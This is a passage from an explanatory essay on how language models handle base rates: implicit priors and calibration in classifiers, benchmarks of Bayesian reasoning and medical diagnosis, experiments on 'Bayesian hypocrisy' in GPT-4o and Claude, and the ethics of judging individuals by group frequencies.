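| Type of question (TREC-6) | 6 | 4.2 | −1.1 |
| Financial sentiment (FPB) | 3 | 9.5 | −2.7 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 3 | 27.9 | −1.8 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of tests.

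On CLINC150, the implicit prior of every untrained model was close to the true frequencies. This is weak evidence that the models contain information about how common each kind of request is, because the 150 classes are about equally common and the options offered for each request came from the correct group of 18 or 19. Jev also classified almost every request correctly, and the average prediction of an accurate, confident classifier will match the class frequencies whatever they are.

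The implicit priors were much further from the actual class frequencies on the other two tasks. Of the financial sentences, 60% were neutral, but Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of 41%, and another model, Nimble-9B, gave it 23%. On HateXplain, 31% of the posts were hate speech, but Jev and the two other decision models gave that class average probabilities between 44% and 58%.

A model could also produce these gaps by drawing the line between offensive posts and hate speech in a different place from the people who labelled the posts, even if its assumptions about frequency are right. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that Nimble-9B may similarly have learned a different notion of positive financial news. It labelled 285 of 565 neutral sentences positive, while the model its developers built it from labelled 159 positive.

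Labels reduced calibration error far more than the label-free correction did. On average over 200 resampled versions of the hate speech data, the correction lowered Jev's calibration error from 27.1 to 25.4 points. When the researchers first recalibrated the model on labelled posts, the error fell to 7.1. Most of the error existed before the class frequencies changed, because Jev was overconfident. It assigned at least 90% confidence to its predictions for 46% of the original test posts, but only 67% of those predictions were right.

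The researchers also tried the two alternatives described above. On financial sentences, the implicit prior lowered Jev's error from 10.7 to 8.9 points, whereas starting from the true class frequencies raised it to 17.2 and dividing by the answers to empty inputs raised it to 47.2. A model's answer to an empty input such as "N/A" can evidently be a poor substitute for its average answer to real sentences.

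As in the experiments with medical images, only the class frequencies changed, so the results provide little evidence about cases where the text within each class changes too. A few hundred labels can also be enough to train a better classifier. DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, overtook Jev on hate speech after training on 100 to 250 labelled posts, but on CLINC150 it did not clearly overtake Jev even with 14,939 labelled requests.

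### Problems that state the base rate

A language model may be able to apply Bayes' rule without being able to state how common a disease is. It may also state the frequency correctly but fail to use it in a diagnosis, so these abilities need separate tests.

When the problem includes the numbers, even an older model can do well. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes a study in which Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier had GPT-4 answer as 500 imaginary clinicians. On a screening problem, it calculated the probability of disease correctly 94% of the time when the disease was common and 93% when it was rare, far better than doctors did in earlier surveys. But GPT-4 showed nine other biases the researchers looked for, such as recommending an operation more often when the question gave the survival rate instead of the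 death rate.

Screening problems appear in many textbooks, so GPT-4 may have recognised the type of question. Filbry, Melo and Gal avoided this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) by inventing protein classes and experiments with random probabilities. They gave models a prior and a series of experimental results, and compared the answers with the exact posterior. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, meaning without first working through intermediate steps. With reasoning, modern models calculated the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

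Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a list of past cases with known outcomes and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. In the simplest version, the cases had no features, so the answer was the base rate. In the next version, each case had one feature, like the sign in the file of 1,000. The researchers also asked the models for a decision, given the costs of each error. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no costly errors on either version when they used reasoning.

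Errors appeared when the cases had three or five features, mostly because the models' probabilities were wrong. Some of this may be a matter of interpretation, because the prompt did not say that the correct answer depended only on how many features a case had. The errors shrank when the researchers let the correct answer depend on which features were present.

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 also had trouble turning probabilities into decisions. Even when given the probability, it chose the better action only 87% to 90% of the time.

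### Base rates that the model must supply

Models do much worse when they have to supply the frequency themselves. Plečko and colleagues compared models' answers with ten American datasets on topics such as health, jobs and crime. One question asked for the probability that a 16-year-old had ever used marijuana. A score of 100 meant the model's answers were statistically indistinguishable from the data, and 0 meant they were no better than an uninformed guess. When the researchers asked for probabilities directly, the best openly available models scored 41 on questions about one characteristic, such as age, and 33 on questions about two to five.

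GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on a selection of the harder questions, but neither reached 46, the score for giving everyone the population average regardless of age, sex or income. Web access did not help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero.

The scoring is strict for rare outcomes. If 10% of a group has a disease, a model that answers 20% scores zero, because always answering 0% would be equally close. A low score therefore does not always mean an answer far from the true rate. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate.

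A model's probability for its next word is no substitute for a base rate. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, converted the records of 660 hospital patients into text and asked Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat whether each patient had a given condition. They took the probability of the answer "Yes" as the probability of disease. This probability was always between 32% and 34%, although 43% of the patients had sepsis, 16% had an irregular heartbeat and 11% had heart failure.

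The implicit prior was thus about one third for all three conditions. Correcting it would fix the average probability but not distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, because the models ranked patients no better than chance (a mean AUC of 0.50). Asking the models to state a percentage gave 0.51. A conventional classifier trained on the same records did better on every condition. Both language models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the study shows that a plausible-looking probability can contain almost no information about prevalence or the patient.

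### Common and rare diseases in open-ended diagnosis

In open-ended diagnosis, the model is not given a list of possible diseases or their frequencies. If it overweights the prior, it will choose common diseases too often. *Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors*, a 2026 benchmark, tests five leading models on 696 short case descriptions covering 58 diseases. First choices were correct in 31.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In 278 of its 476 errors, the weakest model chose the same common disease, although the patients had 45 other diseases between them.

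Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the correct rare disease among its top three choices 99.7% of the time, but ranked it first only 86.3% of the time. The benchmark's explanation is that the model prefers common diseases. That preference is a mistake if the findings rule out the common disease, because its likelihood is then zero and so is its posterior probability, whatever the prior. If the findings fit both diseases, a doctor in an ordinary clinic should usually rank the common one first. Stating more findings that the patient did not have raised Claude's accuracy from 84.5% to 97.0%, which suggests that it needed the alternatives excluded explicitly.

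The prompt can also change which diseases a model expects. Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 cases from a quiz for radiologists and counted how often the correct diagnosis was among its three suggestions:

| Information in the prompt | Correct diagnosis among three |
|---|---|
| No setting | 64.9% |
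| A quiz, where rare diseases are more likely | 70.2% |
| A primary care clinic | 59.9% |

One patient had pelvic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection. The model's first choice was pelvic inflammatory disease, a more common diagnosis, unless the prompt described the case as a quiz. The change is in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but the study did not measure whether it was the right size. The change also shows that describing the setting wrongly can do harm, as when a family doctor uses a clinic's base rate.

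Newer models still have difficulty listing possible diagnoses. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study by Rao and colleagues in which models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at the initial list. The 21 models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, according to *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. A poor list may come from wrong priors, missed symptoms or gaps in medical knowledge.

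### The doctor, the nurse and Person X

Using frequencies about groups of people can seem prejudiced even if the frequencies are correct. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji studied this conflict in 2019. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) describes their experiments and repeats them with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In one experiment, participants imagined a man and a woman at an American hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They also estimated what shares of doctors and nurses perform surgery, which let the researchers calculate a posterior from each person's own estimates. People's second estimates were close to the calculated posteriors.

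In another experiment's scenario, a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and "Person X" said the man was more likely to be a doctor. Of 199 participants, 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors, and participants typically rated Person X as unfair and unintelligent. In a final experiment, the same 348 people did both kinds of task. They used the sex ratio when judging who was a pilot and who was a flight attendant, then gave Person X low ratings for the statement about the doctor, a pattern the researchers call Bayesian hypocrisy.

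The two language models showed the same pattern. Before learning about the surgery, GPT-4o typically gave a 73% probability that the man was the doctor, and Claude typically gave 67%. In the combined experiment, people's median ratings of Person X were 3 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, while GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. When the models could give Person X up to 30 imaginary cents, Claude gave nothing, but it gave 15 cents to someone who said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents in both cases.

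However, the charge of hypocrisy is weaker for the models than for people. Suppose that 70% of the men and 30% of the women on a hospital's staff are doctors and the rest are nurses, and that 50% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery. A man who has performed surgery then has a 99% probability of being a doctor, and a woman who has performed surgery has a 96% probability. Person X is right, though the difference is small. But in at least 99% of trials, the models' answer was that no nurses perform surgery. On that assumption, both people are certainly doctors, so Person X is wrong.

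The same assumption limits what the first experiment shows about the models. If performing surgery proves that someone is a doctor, the posterior is 100% whatever the prior, so the answers don't show how much weight the models gave the prior.

This does not explain all the results. An inaccurate statement isn't necessarily unfair, yet Claude gave Person X the lowest fairness rating every time in the combined experiment. Both models also gave low ratings when Person X made similar statements about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, while people were more lenient about those jobs. Vitali and Banaji consider another defence, that a listener may reasonably suspect Person X of prejudice. They reply that the models had just made an equivalent judgment. That shows the two answers are inconsistent, but a listener still cannot tell why Person X made the statement.

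### Judging a person by a group's frequency

The main argument for using group frequencies is that ignoring them causes more errors if they differ, as with Graham's filter. These errors may harm the people being judged. A doctor who ignored sex when assessing breast cancer risk would give many men needless tests. It also seems wrong to blame someone for a true statement about probabilities, especially if the critic relies on the same statistics.

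One objection is that the errors fall on particular people. If the man is the doctor in 70 of 100 pairs, always guessing the man is right 70 times. In the other 30 pairs, a female doctor is taken for a nurse, while no male doctor ever is. A female doctor may face this mistake every working day, so counting errors can understate the harm.

Decision thresholds can take some of this harm into account. One can believe the man is more likely to be the doctor and still ask, because asking takes little effort and a wrong guess may insult someone. This separates the probability from the action but does not satisfy people who think the belief itself can wrong someone.

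Another objection is that the frequency may result from past unfairness, and using it may help preserve that unfairness. If a hospital prefers men for surgical training because most surgeons are men, most surgeons will continue to be men. The prediction then seems accurate partly because people acted on it. This objection is weaker when the frequency has a biological cause and decisions based on it do not change it, as with breast cancer.

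A third objection is that people should be judged on their own conduct. In the rodeo example from the discussion of the cab problem, 990 of 1,000 spectators had not paid. Fining every spectator would be correct 99% of the time, but it would punish the ten who had paid, with no evidence to distinguish them from the others. Defenders of group frequencies can answer that all evidence about a person relies on what is true of similar cases. Even inferring that someone who performs surgery is a doctor depends on how often doctors and nurses operate. Still, performing surgery is something the person did, whereas the sex ratio mostly reflects what other people did.

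As with the flagged admissions essays, the group's frequency matters less once there is strong evidence about the individual. In the example, the probabilities for the man and the woman differ by 40 percentage points before the surgery and by less than 4 afterwards. Ignoring the group then loses little accuracy and avoids much of the harm. Using the frequency is easier to justify when there is no such evidence and the decision is meant to help the person, as in medical screening.

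A language model can use a group frequency without anyone intending it to. If a company asks a model to sort job applications, the model may associate a profession with men because the two often appear together in its training text. Removing the applicant's sex may not prevent this, since names, hobbies and schools can reveal it. The company can test for the effect by changing only the name and pronouns in a set of applications and comparing the model's average predictions for the two versions.
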